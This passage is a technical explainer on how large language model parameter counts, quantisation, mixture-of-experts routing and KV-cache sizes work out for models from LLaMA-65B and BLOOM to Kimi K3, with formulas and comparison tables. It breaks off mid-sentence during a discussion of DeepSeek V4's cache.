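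$$80\times(4\times 8192^2+3\times 8192\times 22016)+2\times 32000\times 8192\approx 65.3\ \text{billion}$$

Touvron and colleagues list 65.2 billion, apparently because they cut off the later digits. The same steps work for the other two families:

| | LLaMA-65B | BLOOM | ChatGLM-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 70 | 28 |
| List length *d* | 8,192 | 14,336 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward width | 22,016 | 57,344 | 16,384 |
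| Vocabulary rows | 32,000 | 250,880 | 130,528 |
| Attention, per layer | 268 million | 822 million | 67 million |
| Feed-forward, per layer | 541 million | 1,644 million | 134 million |
| All layers | 64.8 billion | 172.6 billion | 5.64 billion |
| Embeddings | 0.5 billion (two matrices) | 3.6 billion | 0.53 billion |
| Total | 65.3 billion | 176.2 billion | 6.17 billion |

BigScience's model page lists 176,247,271,424 parameters for BLOOM, about 13.1 million more than the formula gives. The difference exactly matches the number of parameters the formula omits, which are the LayerNorm parameters and the biases added after matrix multiplications.

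The page also implies that the embedding table has 250,880 rows, 200 more than the vocabulary size of 250,680 given by Le Scao and colleagues. The difference is probably the 200 tokens they reserved for future uses, because they wanted a size divisible by 128 and only the larger number is.

THUDM, the Tsinghua group that published ChatGLM-6B, gives the feed-forward width in the model's configuration file but not the number of matrices. With two matrices and a shared embedding table, the model would have 6.17 billion parameters, which fits the official 6.2 billion. A third matrix would bring the total to about 8 billion, so ChatGLM-6B can't have the gated feed-forward network of GLM-130B.

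LLaMA's 3*df* is close to 8*d*², so the layers in all three models hold roughly 12*Ld*² parameters. Doubling the number of layers doubles this figure, and doubling *d* quadruples it. BLOOM has ten fewer layers than LLaMA-65B but 2.7 times as many parameters, because its *d* is much larger. The choice between depth and width also affects speed, because layers have to run one after another, whereas several GPUs can share the work on a wide matrix.

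The 12*Ld*² rule can be far off for newer models. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B has 64 layers and a *d* of 4,096, according to Raschka's gallery, so the rule predicts only 13 billion parameters. Most of the rest must be in feed-forward networks far wider than LLaMA's. The rule also fails for small models with large vocabularies. Embeddings make up 2% of the parameters in the largest BLOOM model, but BigScience's count for BLOOM-1.1B is 385 million out of 1,065 million. In the 560-million-parameter version, they make up nearly half.

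### Memory and quantisation

Developers commonly train and publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, LLaMA-65B takes up 131 GB and BLOOM takes up 352 GB. Using eight bits per parameter halves these sizes, and using four bits reduces them to a quarter, or 33 GB and 88 GB.

Reducing the number of bits is called quantisation. A simple method divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale *s* per block, plus a small whole number *q* for each weight:

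$$s=\frac{\max|w|}{7},\qquad q=\text{round}(w/s),\qquad w\approx s\,q$$

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.12, −0.07, 0.35 and −0.21. With a scale of 0.05, they are stored as the whole numbers 2, −1, 7 and −4, each of which fits into four bits. When the model runs, the program multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.10, −0.05, 0.35 and −0.20. If the third weight were 3.5 instead, the scale would be 0.5 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Extreme values therefore make a model hard to compress, and blocks are kept small to limit how many weights each extreme value affects.

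A model needs more memory than its weights take up. For ChatGLM-6B, Zhipu AI first gave minimums of 19 GB of GPU memory at 16 bits, 10 GB at 8 bits and 6 GB at 4 bits, and later lowered the 16-bit figure to 13 GB. The weights alone would take 12.3, 6.2 and 3.1 GB at these precisions. The rest holds intermediate results, the KV cache and any parts of the model that stay at higher precision.

Rounding a model's weights after training can make the model worse. Google therefore also publishes versions of its Gemma 4 models made with quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding so that the model learns to compensate for it. According to Google, these versions perform almost as well as the originals.

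Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 in this way from supervised fine-tuning onwards. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but Willison puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The format, MXFP4, stores four bits per weight plus an exponent shared by a whole block, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack. In the standard version, 32 weights share an 8-bit exponent, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. If Moonshot left between one and three per cent of the parameters at 16 bits, that would account for the rest.

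### What hardware each size needs

The smallest current models run on phones. Google's mobile version of Gemma 4 E2B needs 1.1 GB of memory, partly because it stores some layers at two bits per weight. Gemma 4 12B needs 6.7 GB at 4 bits, which many laptops and gaming cards have. The 31B model needs 17.5 GB at 4 bits and fits on a gaming card with 24 GB, but at 16 bits it needs 69.9 GB and therefore a data-centre GPU. Google's figures for the 12B and 31B models include 20% for overhead but exclude the KV cache, which can become large with long texts.

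Some small desktop computers have enough memory to run large models that have been compressed. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka reports that Laguna S 2.1, a mixture-of-experts model with 118 billion parameters, just about runs on his DGX Spark, a compact Nvidia computer, in less than 80 GB of memory.

The largest models need servers. BLOOM at 16 bits is too big for four 80 GB GPUs, and BigScience ran its public version on a cloud machine with 16 GPUs. According to the instructions for vLLM, a program for serving models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 or AMD MI355X GPUs, and several such machines under real traffic. Eight of these GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, and the weights alone fill two thirds of it. Fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it at the same precision.

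### Why developers release several sizes

LLaMA's four sizes suit different budgets for running a model. Touvron and colleagues argued that once a model is widely used, the cost of running it matters more than the cost of training it. Earlier research had asked how to get the best model from a fixed training budget.

The accuracy lost by choosing a smaller model depends on the task. Between the smallest and largest LLaMA models, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.2% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and from 11.0% to 50.9% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The two largest models also trained on 40% more text than the others, so size is not the only cause of these gains.

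Gemma 4 shows a similar pattern, with much higher scores. Google reports 60.0%, 69.4%, 77.2% and 85.2% on MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for the E2B, E4B, 12B and 31B models. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the scores are 37.5%, 42.5%, 77.5% and 89.2%. The AIME gain is only 5 percentage points from E2B to E4B but 35 points from E4B to 12B, which is a good reason to find the memory for the 12B model when the task is hard mathematics.

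A range of sizes is also useful for research because it lets researchers compare model families at matching sizes, as Le Scao and colleagues did with BLOOM and Meta's earlier OPT models.

The table below lists dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The memory columns cover the weights only, without overhead.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Layers | 16 bits | 4 bits |
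|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 2022 | 0.56 | 24 | 1.1 GB | 0.3 GB |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 2022 | 1.07 | 24 | 2.1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 2022 | 1.72 | 24 | 3.4 GB | 0.9 GB |
| BLOOM-3B | 2022 | 3.0 | 30 | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2022 | 7.1 | 30 | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176.2 | 70 | 352 GB | 88 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 6.7 | 32 | 13 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 2023 | 13.0 | 40 | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
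| LLaMA-33B | 2023 | 32.5 | 60 | 65 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 65.3 | 80 | 131 GB | 33 GB |
| ChatGLM-6B | 2023 | 6.2 | 28 | 12 GB | 3.1 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405.8 | 126 | 812 GB | 203 GB |
| Antares 1B (Cisco) | 2026 | 1 | 40 | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2026 | 5.1 | 35 | 10 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2026 | 8 | 42 | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 12 | 48 | 24 GB | 6 GB |
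| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 27 | 64 | 54 GB | 14 GB |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 2026 | 29.6 | 52 | 59 GB | 15 GB |
| Granite 4.1 30B (IBM) | 2026 | 30 | 64 | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 30.7 | 60 | 61 GB | 15 GB |

Dense models have become much smaller since Llama 3.1 405B. The largest one from 2026 in Raschka's gallery is a coding model with 33 billion parameters, about the size of the second-largest LLaMA. All the larger 2026 models there are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Small dense models have also improved enough to replace bigger ones. Gemma 4 E4B scores slightly higher on MMLU Pro than the previous generation's Gemma 3 27B, which scored 67.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because Google tested the older one without a thinking mode.

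### Where the count misleads

In an ordinary dense model, each weight in the layers is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the parameter count is a fair guide to computation as well as memory. Looped models run some of their layers more than once with the same weights, so they do more computation per token than an ordinary dense model with the same number of parameters.

Nanbeige 4.2, a small model from July 2026, runs each token through its full stack of 22 layers twice. It has about 4 billion parameters, 3 billion of them outside the embeddings, so its layers do as much computation as 6 billion parameters used once. Reusing the layers saves memory for weights but not for the KV cache, since each pass produces its own keys and values. Raschka, citing the model's technical report, writes that two passes gave the best trade-off and kept about 75% of the token efficiency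 of a standard architecture. Further passes brought almost no gain and made training much slower.

Other developers repeat only the middle of the stack:

| Model | Distinct layers | Repeated layers | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.2 | 22 | All 22, run twice | 44 |
| Nvidia's 4B looped model | 36 | Middle 20, run twice | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | Middle 12, run three times | 48 |
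| GLM-5.4 | 78 | Layers 27 to 54, run twice | 106 |

Large models can use looping as well as those built for small devices. GLM-5.4, the latest model in the ChatGLM line, has 78 layers, the same number as GLM-5, and about 750 billion parameters, compared with GLM-5's 744 billion, but it applies 28 of the layers a second time. Storing 106 separate layers of the same kind would take roughly a trillion parameters. The second pass saves some computation because its attention reuses the earlier tokens that the first pass selected and adds only a window of 128 nearby ones.

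Some models do less computation than their size suggests. The "E" in Gemma 4 E2B stands for "effective", because the model stores 5.1 billion parameters but its computation is closer to that of a model with 2.3 billion. Much of the difference lies in tables that give every layer its own small embedding for each token. The program looks up only one row per layer for each token, so the tables take up memory but need hardly any arithmetic. Much larger models also use lookup tables. Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat model of November 2026 keeps about 135 billion parameters in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens.

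## Mixture-of-experts models and their two sizes

Most large open-weight models of 2026 replace the feed-forward network in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model therefore has two sizes: its total parameters, which determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, the ones it uses for a single token, which determine how much computation each token takes. BLOOM has a sixteenth of Kimi K3's total parameters but needs more computation per token, because it uses all 176 billion of its parameters and K3 uses only 104 billion.

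### How an expert layer works

When a token's list *x* reaches an expert layer, the model takes these steps:

1. A router, usually a single matrix with one row per expert, computes a score *s<sub>i</sub>* for each of the *n* experts.
2. The program keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It turns the *k* scores into weights that add up to one.
4. The chosen experts process *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.
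5. If the layer has shared experts, they process every token, and the layer adds their output as well.

Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, and He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, both write the layer in roughly this form, where *K* is the set of chosen experts:

$$y=\sum_{j}E_j^{\text{shared}}(x)+\sum_{i\in K}g_i\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in K}e^{s_j}}$$

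Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two for each token, and one token's scores are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The layer selects experts 1 and 3, which have the highest scores, and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs 10 at some position in the list and expert 3 outputs −2, the layer adds about 6.8 there. Experts 2 and 4 are not used for this token, but they may be used for the next. Any division of labour among the experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them subjects.

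Shared experts are optional, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's 816-billion-parameter model do without them. Using statistical theory, He and colleagues argue that a shared expert picks up patterns common to all inputs, so the routed experts don't each have to learn them. In practice the benefit seems modest. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a large study by the Chinese company Ant Group, found that shared experts had only a secondary effect on efficiency. One practical advantage, described in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), is that a GPU can run the shared expert while it waits for tokens to travel to and from the routed ones.

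### Load balancing

Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Only the chosen experts learn from a token, so if expert 1 does slightly better early in training, the router sends it more tokens, it improves, and the others stay close to their random starting point. The developer must still store the experts that the model hardly uses. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the experts are on different GPUs and the other GPUs sit idle until the busiest one finishes.

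The older remedy adds a penalty, the auxiliary loss, to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\,p_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of all selections that went to expert *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability the router gave it, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the router in the example picks experts 1 and 2 for every token, with an average probability of 0.4 each. The sum is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If tokens and probabilities were spread evenly, it would be 0.25. Training can't adjust *f<sub>i</sub>* directly, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. Instead, it lowers *p<sub>i</sub>*, most strongly for the experts selected most often.

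The penalty competes with the model's task of predicting text. For *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7.5 billion parameters at the German company Aleph Alpha. Adding an auxiliary loss to a model that already had another balancing method raised its average prediction error from 0.657 to 0.685 bits per byte of text. A rescaled version of the penalty raised it less, to 0.676. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

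DeepSeek's remedy gives each expert a bias *b<sub>i</sub>*, which the program adds to the expert's score when selecting experts but not when computing their weights. After each training step, the program raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that received too many. In the example, a bias of +0.4 for expert 2 and −0.4 for expert 3 would change their scores to 0.9 and 0.6, so expert 2 would replace expert 3. Its weight would still come from its original score of 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 combines these biases with a small auxiliary loss. The developer has to choose how far the biases move at each step, and a poor choice makes them lag or overshoot.

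Kimi K3 uses quantile balancing, which calculates the bias instead of adjusting it step by step. The method comes from a February 2026 blog post by Jianlin Su, available in English as *MoE World Tour*. Su treats routing as an assignment problem: each token gets *k* experts, each expert gets the same number of tokens, and the total score should be as high as possible. The biases that solve this problem lead to the following update:

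$$b_i=\text{quantile}_{k/n}\{\tau_t-s_{t,i}\}$$

For token *t*, *τ<sub>t</sub>* is the cutoff score an expert has to beat to be among the chosen *k*. The difference in the brackets is therefore the bias that expert *i* would need to receive that token. If there are six tokens, for example, each of the four experts should get three. If expert 2 would need biases of −0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.0 to receive them, any bias between 0.3 and 0.7 gives it exactly three tokens. The result is only approximate because all the biases change at once, and the program repeats the calculation at every step. Moonshot AI says the method removes a sensitive setting that developers otherwise have to tune.

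A large training run spreads each batch over many GPUs, so no single GPU has all the needed biases. The open project Marin calculates a quantile on each GPU and averages the results, which generally gives a different number from the quantile of the whole batch. Moonshot adds up histograms from all the GPUs, so the accuracy of its result depends on how narrow the bars are. Neitemeier and colleagues calculate the exact quantile by counting twice, first coarsely and then finely. In the worst layer, the busiest expert exceeded its fair share by 74% with this method, compared with 92% with averaging. Prediction error was also lower on all six test sets.

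Even exact biases balance the load only across the whole batch. A small group of tokens that a few GPUs process together might consist mostly of computer code and need the same few experts. In Neitemeier and colleagues' models, the busiest expert in such a group still received more than six times an equal share of tokens. Developers therefore combine several methods. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a South Korean model with 384 experts per layer, lists biases, auxiliary losses whose strength varies by layer, and random noise in the router that fades during training. Another option is to copy busy experts onto additional GPUs, which does not change the router's choices.

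### From Mixtral to Kimi K3

The idea of a gate that divides work among experts goes back to 1991, and large sparse versions to 2017. Google later trained a multilingual model with more than 600 billion parameters on 2,048 of its own TPU chips. BigScience did not consider mixture-of-experts models for BLOOM because it had Nvidia GPUs, and no widely used software could train such models on GPUs at that scale.

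The French company Mistral made the design popular among open-weight models with Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. Despite its name, it has about 47 billion parameters in total, not 56 billion, because only the feed-forward networks exist in eight copies.

DeepSeek then split the experts into smaller ones. A router that chooses two of eight experts has 28 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the router chooses eight of the resulting 32, there are about 10.5 million combinations, while the model stores and computes the same amount. DeepSeek also added shared experts. Moonshot used this layout for Kimi K2, with more experts.

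| Model | Routed experts used | Share of routed experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 2 of 8 | 25% | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 16 of 896 | 1.8% | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

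Other developers have also grown their models mainly by adding experts. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SK Telecom increased the number of routed experts from 192 to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Korean company Kakao chose this approach because, beyond 100 billion parameters, making every list longer becomes too expensive to run, whereas extra experts add capacity with almost no extra computation per token.

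### Latent experts

K3 also differs from K2 in using latent experts, which work on a compressed version of the token's list of numbers. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *LatentMoE*. They developed it at Nvidia after calculating how much time each part of the computation takes when Qwen3-235B runs on 64 of the company's GB200 GPUs, with each GPU holding two experts per layer.

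The bottleneck in running a mixture-of-experts model depends on how many tokens the machine handles at once. With few tokens, the GPUs spend most of their time reading the experts' weights from memory. An expert has to process about 1,400 tokens at a time before its arithmetic takes longer than reading its weights, and services that have to respond quickly usually supply a few hundred. With many tokens, the bottleneck is moving the tokens' data between GPUs, which takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic.

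Both costs shrink if the experts receive shorter lists. A latent expert layer therefore multiplies *x* by a matrix *W*<sub>↓</sub> that shortens it, sends the short list to the experts, adds up their outputs and restores the original length with a second matrix:

$$y=\sum_jE_j^{\text{shared}}(x)+W_{\uparrow}\sum_{i\in K}g_i\,E_i(W_{\downarrow}x)$$

The router and the shared experts still use the full list. The developer can keep the savings or use them to add experts. Elango and colleagues recommend adding experts. If the list is a quarter as long, the model can have four times as many experts and use four times as many per token with roughly the same computing resources. In their trials, with models of up to 95 billion parameters, latent experts consistently gave higher accuracy for the same computation and the same number of parameters. In a similar comparison in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025),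 a model that used 22 of 512 experts on lists of length 1,024 beat one that used 6 of 128 on lists of length 4,096 on every task tested. However, a list that is too short loses information the experts need.

K3 shortens its lists from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which, according to SGLang, halves both the traffic between GPUs and the size of each expert. Sixteen lists of 3,584 numbers hold as much data as eight of 7,168, so K3 uses twice as many experts per token as K2 without sending more data in each layer. Marin also halves its lists, as does Meta's 816-billion-parameter model.

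### Total and active parameters in 2026

The dimensions that Moonshot AI publishes for K3 show where the two sizes come from. Each routed expert has three matrices that connect lists of 3,584 and 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the routed experts hold

$$92\times896\times(3\times3584\times3072)\approx2.72\ \text{trillion}$$

parameters, about 97% of the model. A token uses 16 experts per layer, which comes to 48.6 billion parameters. The other 55 billion or so of the 104 billion active parameters are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that every token passes through. This is why K3 uses 1.8% of its routed experts but 3.7% of its parameters.

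The figures below are from Raschka's gallery and the reports on A.X K2 and Motif 3.

| Model | Developer | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| LongCat (November) | Meituan | 1,600 | about 48 | 3% |
| 1T model (October) | Mistral | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 | 41 | 4.2% |
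| 816B model (October) | Meta | 816 | 42 | 5.1% |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 770 | 49 | 6.4% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 744 | 40 | 5.4% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 | 33 | 4.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 | 55 | 10% |
| Marin base model | Marin | 535 | 22.8 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 397 | 17 | 4.3% |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 | 13.2 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
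| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 | 3 | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 (MoE version) | Google | 25.2 | 3.8 | 15.1% |

Most of the large models use between 3% and 6% of their parameters per token. The two smallest models use a larger share, probably because attention and embeddings make up more of their parameters. Every model in the table except K3 uses fewer parameters per token than LLaMA-65B did in 2023.

Active parameter counts are not perfectly comparable. Marin's count excludes the embeddings, while some developers include the output matrix. The count can also vary from token to token. LongCat's router selects 12 experts from 768 ordinary ones and 128 "identity" experts, which return their input unchanged. A token routed to several identity experts needs less computation, so LongCat's active count of 48 billion is approximate. One model from September 2026 uses 8 billion parameters per token when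 processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

### What sparsity buys

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure the benefit. They define efficiency leverage as the computation a dense model needs to reach a certain prediction error, divided by what an MoE model needs to reach the same one:

$$EL=\frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

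The leverage rose steadily as the share of active experts fell, following a power law, and it was greater for larger training budgets. Expert size also mattered. Tian and colleagues measure it as twice the length of the token's list divided by the expert's width, and values between 8 and 12 worked best. The large models A.X K2 and Motif 3 fall below this range, at 7 and 6.4, so their experts are somewhat larger than those that worked best in the study.

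To test the law, Ant trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model reached a slightly lower prediction error and slightly better test scores with less than a seventh of the computation. This is good evidence because the law predicted the result in advance and both models were trained on the same data. However, the MoE model takes up almost three times as much memory as the dense model.

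The evidence at the largest sizes is weaker. Li writes that Moonshot found gains from adding experts to Kimi K2 at a fixed number of active parameters. For K3, Moonshot AI reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, but that figure also includes the effects of new attention, attention residuals, and better data and training methods, so we can't tell from it how much the extra experts contributed.

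### What sparsity costs

An MoE model has to keep all its experts available, because the router may choose any of them for the next token. When the experts don't fit on one GPU, tokens have to be sent between GPUs. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of server layout, network and ways of dividing up the model. On average, communication took 89.4% of the total time, more than eight times as long as computation. That is close to the ratio Elango and colleagues calculated for Qwen3-235B. But the average includes some poor set-ups. The fastest took 0.23 seconds and the slowest 3.55, so a good set-up avoids much of the delay.

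K3 can run on eight of the largest GPUs, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more with fast connections between them. Running a very sparse model efficiently also takes many users. In Elango and colleagues' example, each expert needs 1,400 tokens to run efficiently, which requires about 23,000 tokens at once because each token uses only 8 of the 128 experts. The same formula with K3's dimensions gives about 1,000 tokens per expert and 56,000 at once. A chatbot normally writes one token at a time for each user, so only a very large service comes close. A university or small company that rents the same GPUs leaves most of the GPUs' computing power idle and pays more for each token.

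Sparsity can help people with limited hardware when the model is small. With a single user, generation speed depends mostly on how fast the computer reads weights from memory, and it reads only the active ones. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B needs about as much memory as a dense model with 35 billion parameters, roughly 18 GB at four bits per weight, but uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. It should therefore generate text several times faster than a dense model of the same size on the same machine. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters are still too large for these users to run.

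### Lookup tables

Experts are one way to store parameters that most tokens don't use. Lookup tables are another, and they take less computation. An ordinary embedding table has one row per token. An n-gram table has rows for short sequences, so "lake froze over" can have its own row, which the model adds to the vector it already has for "over".

Storing a row for every sequence would be impossible, because LongCat's vocabulary of 163,840 tokens allows about 27 billion pairs and over four quadrillion triples. Developers therefore use a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence into a row number. Different sequences sometimes get the same row, so the model looks up several rows with different hash functions, and two sequences are unlikely to share all of those rows.

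An experimental Qwen model from August 2026 has 125 billion ordinary parameters and another 51 billion in an n-gram table with about 320 million rows, or roughly 160 numbers per row. The table uses 16 hash functions, so if each one supplies a row, the model reads about 2,600 of the 51 billion numbers for each token. The September model that reads and writes with different numbers of parameters has larger tables, with 196 billion parameters in them and 552 billion in the rest of the model.

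Tables can use cheaper memory than experts. A router can choose experts only once the token has reached their layer, but a table's row number depends only on the text, so the program can compute it in advance and fetch the row from ordinary computer memory, which costs much less than GPU memory. However, a table is less flexible. It supplies the same row for "lake froze over" in a weather report and in a poem, so the rest of the model has to account for the difference in context.

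## Attention and the memory cost of long texts

The KV cache grows with every token, and for a long text it can take up more memory than the model's weights, whose size is fixed. Most changes to attention since LLaMA either shrink this cache or reduce how much of it the model reads for each new token.

### The size of the KV cache

To write a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change as the text grows, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The program therefore stores them instead of processing the whole text again for every new token. The space this takes per token is

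$$\text{bytes}=2\times L\times n_{\text{kv}}\times d_h\times b$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, *L* is the number of layers, *n*<sub>kv</sub> the number of heads in each layer that have their own keys and values, *d<sub>h</sub>* the length of a key, and *b* the bytes per number. LLaMA-65B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and every head has its own keys and values of 128 numbers:

$$2\times80\times64\times128\times2=2{,}621{,}440\ \text{bytes}=2.5\ \text{MiB}$$

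A KiB is 1,024 bytes, a MiB is 1,024 KiB, a GiB is 1,024 MiB and a TiB is 1,024 GiB. Meta trained LLaMA on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that length, LLaMA-65B needs 5 GiB of cache, which is small compared with its 131 GB of weights. Many current models accept 1,048,576 tokens, usually rounded to a million. LLaMA-65B would need 2.5 TiB of cache for a text that long, about 21 times the size of its weights, and each user would need a separate cache.

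Kimi K3 has 43 times as many parameters as LLaMA-65B, but its cache is about 95 times smaller per token. Only 24 of its 93 layers have a cache that grows with the text, and each of these stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token, according to the configuration listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. At 2 bytes per number, the 24 layers need 24 × 576 × 2 bytes, or 27 KiB, per token and 27 GiB for a million tokens. The other 69 layers add 0.4 GiB in total, however long the text is.

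Long texts also take longer to process. The program must read the whole cache for each new token, so writing slows down as the text grows. For a prompt, the number of comparisons between queries and keys grows with the square of the length, so 1,048,576 tokens require about 262,000 times as many as 2,048 tokens do.

### Sharing and compressing keys and values

The simplest way to shrink the cache is to let several heads use the same keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the query heads in a layer share one set. ChatGLM2-6B, the 2023 successor to ChatGLM-6B, nearly did this, using two sets for 32 query heads, which cut the cache from 448 to 28 KiB per token. Most developers chose grouped-query attention (GQA), which keeps more sets and shares each one among a group of query heads. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache takes 256 KiB per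 token instead of 1 MiB. The heads in a group can still weight tokens differently because their queries differ, but the layer has fewer distinct keys and values.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced, stores a compressed list *c<sub>t</sub>* for each token and rebuilds the keys and values of every head *h* from it:

$$c_t=W_c\,x_t,\qquad k_t^{(h)}=W_k^{(h)}c_t,\qquad v_t^{(h)}=W_v^{(h)}c_t$$

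In MLA, each head has its own matrices and so its own keys and values, unlike in GQA. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), an MLA layer in Moonshot's smaller models stores one list of 576 numbers per token, made up of the compressed list and a short extra key that carries the RoPE rotation. Kimi K2 has 61 such layers, which comes to 68.6 KiB per token. In K3, storing separate keys and values for all 96 heads would take 24,576 numbers per token in each layer, about 43 times as many as MLA stores.

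MLA's drawback is extra arithmetic. Rebuilding every old key for each new token would be slow, so the program applies the matrix to the query instead:

$$q\cdot(W_k c)=(W_k^\top q)\cdot c$$

It does this once per head and then compares the result directly with the stored lists. Each comparison now uses lists of 512 numbers instead of 128, so it takes about four times as much arithmetic. SemiAnalysis considers this a good trade-off for models that write long chains of reasoning, but a poor one for agents that mostly read long inputs.

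### Sliding windows

A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, often the last 512 or 1,024, so the program can discard older keys and values. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because the tokens in the window attended to earlier tokens in lower layers. Developers mix in global layers, which use ordinary attention, to give the model direct access to the whole text. Gemma 4 12B has 40 windowed layers and 8 global ones, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, has 55 windowed and 11 global.

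Raschka gives the full dimensions of Domyn Edge, a small model from October 2026, so the saving can be calculated. Its 24 windowed layers store 48 KiB per token and its 12 global layers store 96 KiB. With 262,144 tokens, the global layers need 24 GiB, but the windowed layers need only 48 MiB because their cache stops growing after 1,024 tokens. Raschka's figure of 144 KiB per token counts both kinds of layer, so it overstates how fast the cache grows on a long text. His figures of 330 KiB for Gemma 4 12B and 484 KiB for Inkling overstate the growth for the same reason. Gemma also saves memory by using the same list as both key and value in its global layers.

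### Reading only part of the cache

DeepSeek Sparse Attention keeps every token in the cache but reads only a few of them at each step:

1. The layer stores a short additional key for every token, separate from the ones used for attention.
2. A small component, the indexer, compares the new token with all these short keys and gives every earlier token a score.
3. The program selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or all of them if the text is shorter.
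4. The layer carries out ordinary attention on the selected tokens only.

In the main architectural change from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, Moonshot converted the 24 MLA layers to sparse attention, as Raschka describes, and kept the 69 layers of linear attention. This saves time, because at the end of a million-token text each converted layer attends to only 0.2% of the tokens. The other tokens stay in the cache, where the indexer can select them at the next step. The cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token because the converted layers also have to store the indexer's keys.

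All 78 layers of GLM-5 use the same method. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the text length and becomes the largest part of the total on very long texts. A June 2026 update of GLM-5 runs the full indexer in one layer and reuses its selection in the next three. If the indexer doesn't select an important token, that layer can't use the token at that step, and neither can any layers that reuse the selection.

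DeepSeek V4 stores fewer entries as well. Some of its layers merge every four tokens into one entry and let an indexer choose among the entries. Others merge 128 tokens at a time and attend to all the results, which is affordable because a million tokens leave only 8,192 entries. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 21 layers of the first type and 20 of the second. With 512 numbers per entry and 128 per indexer key, the growing cache takes

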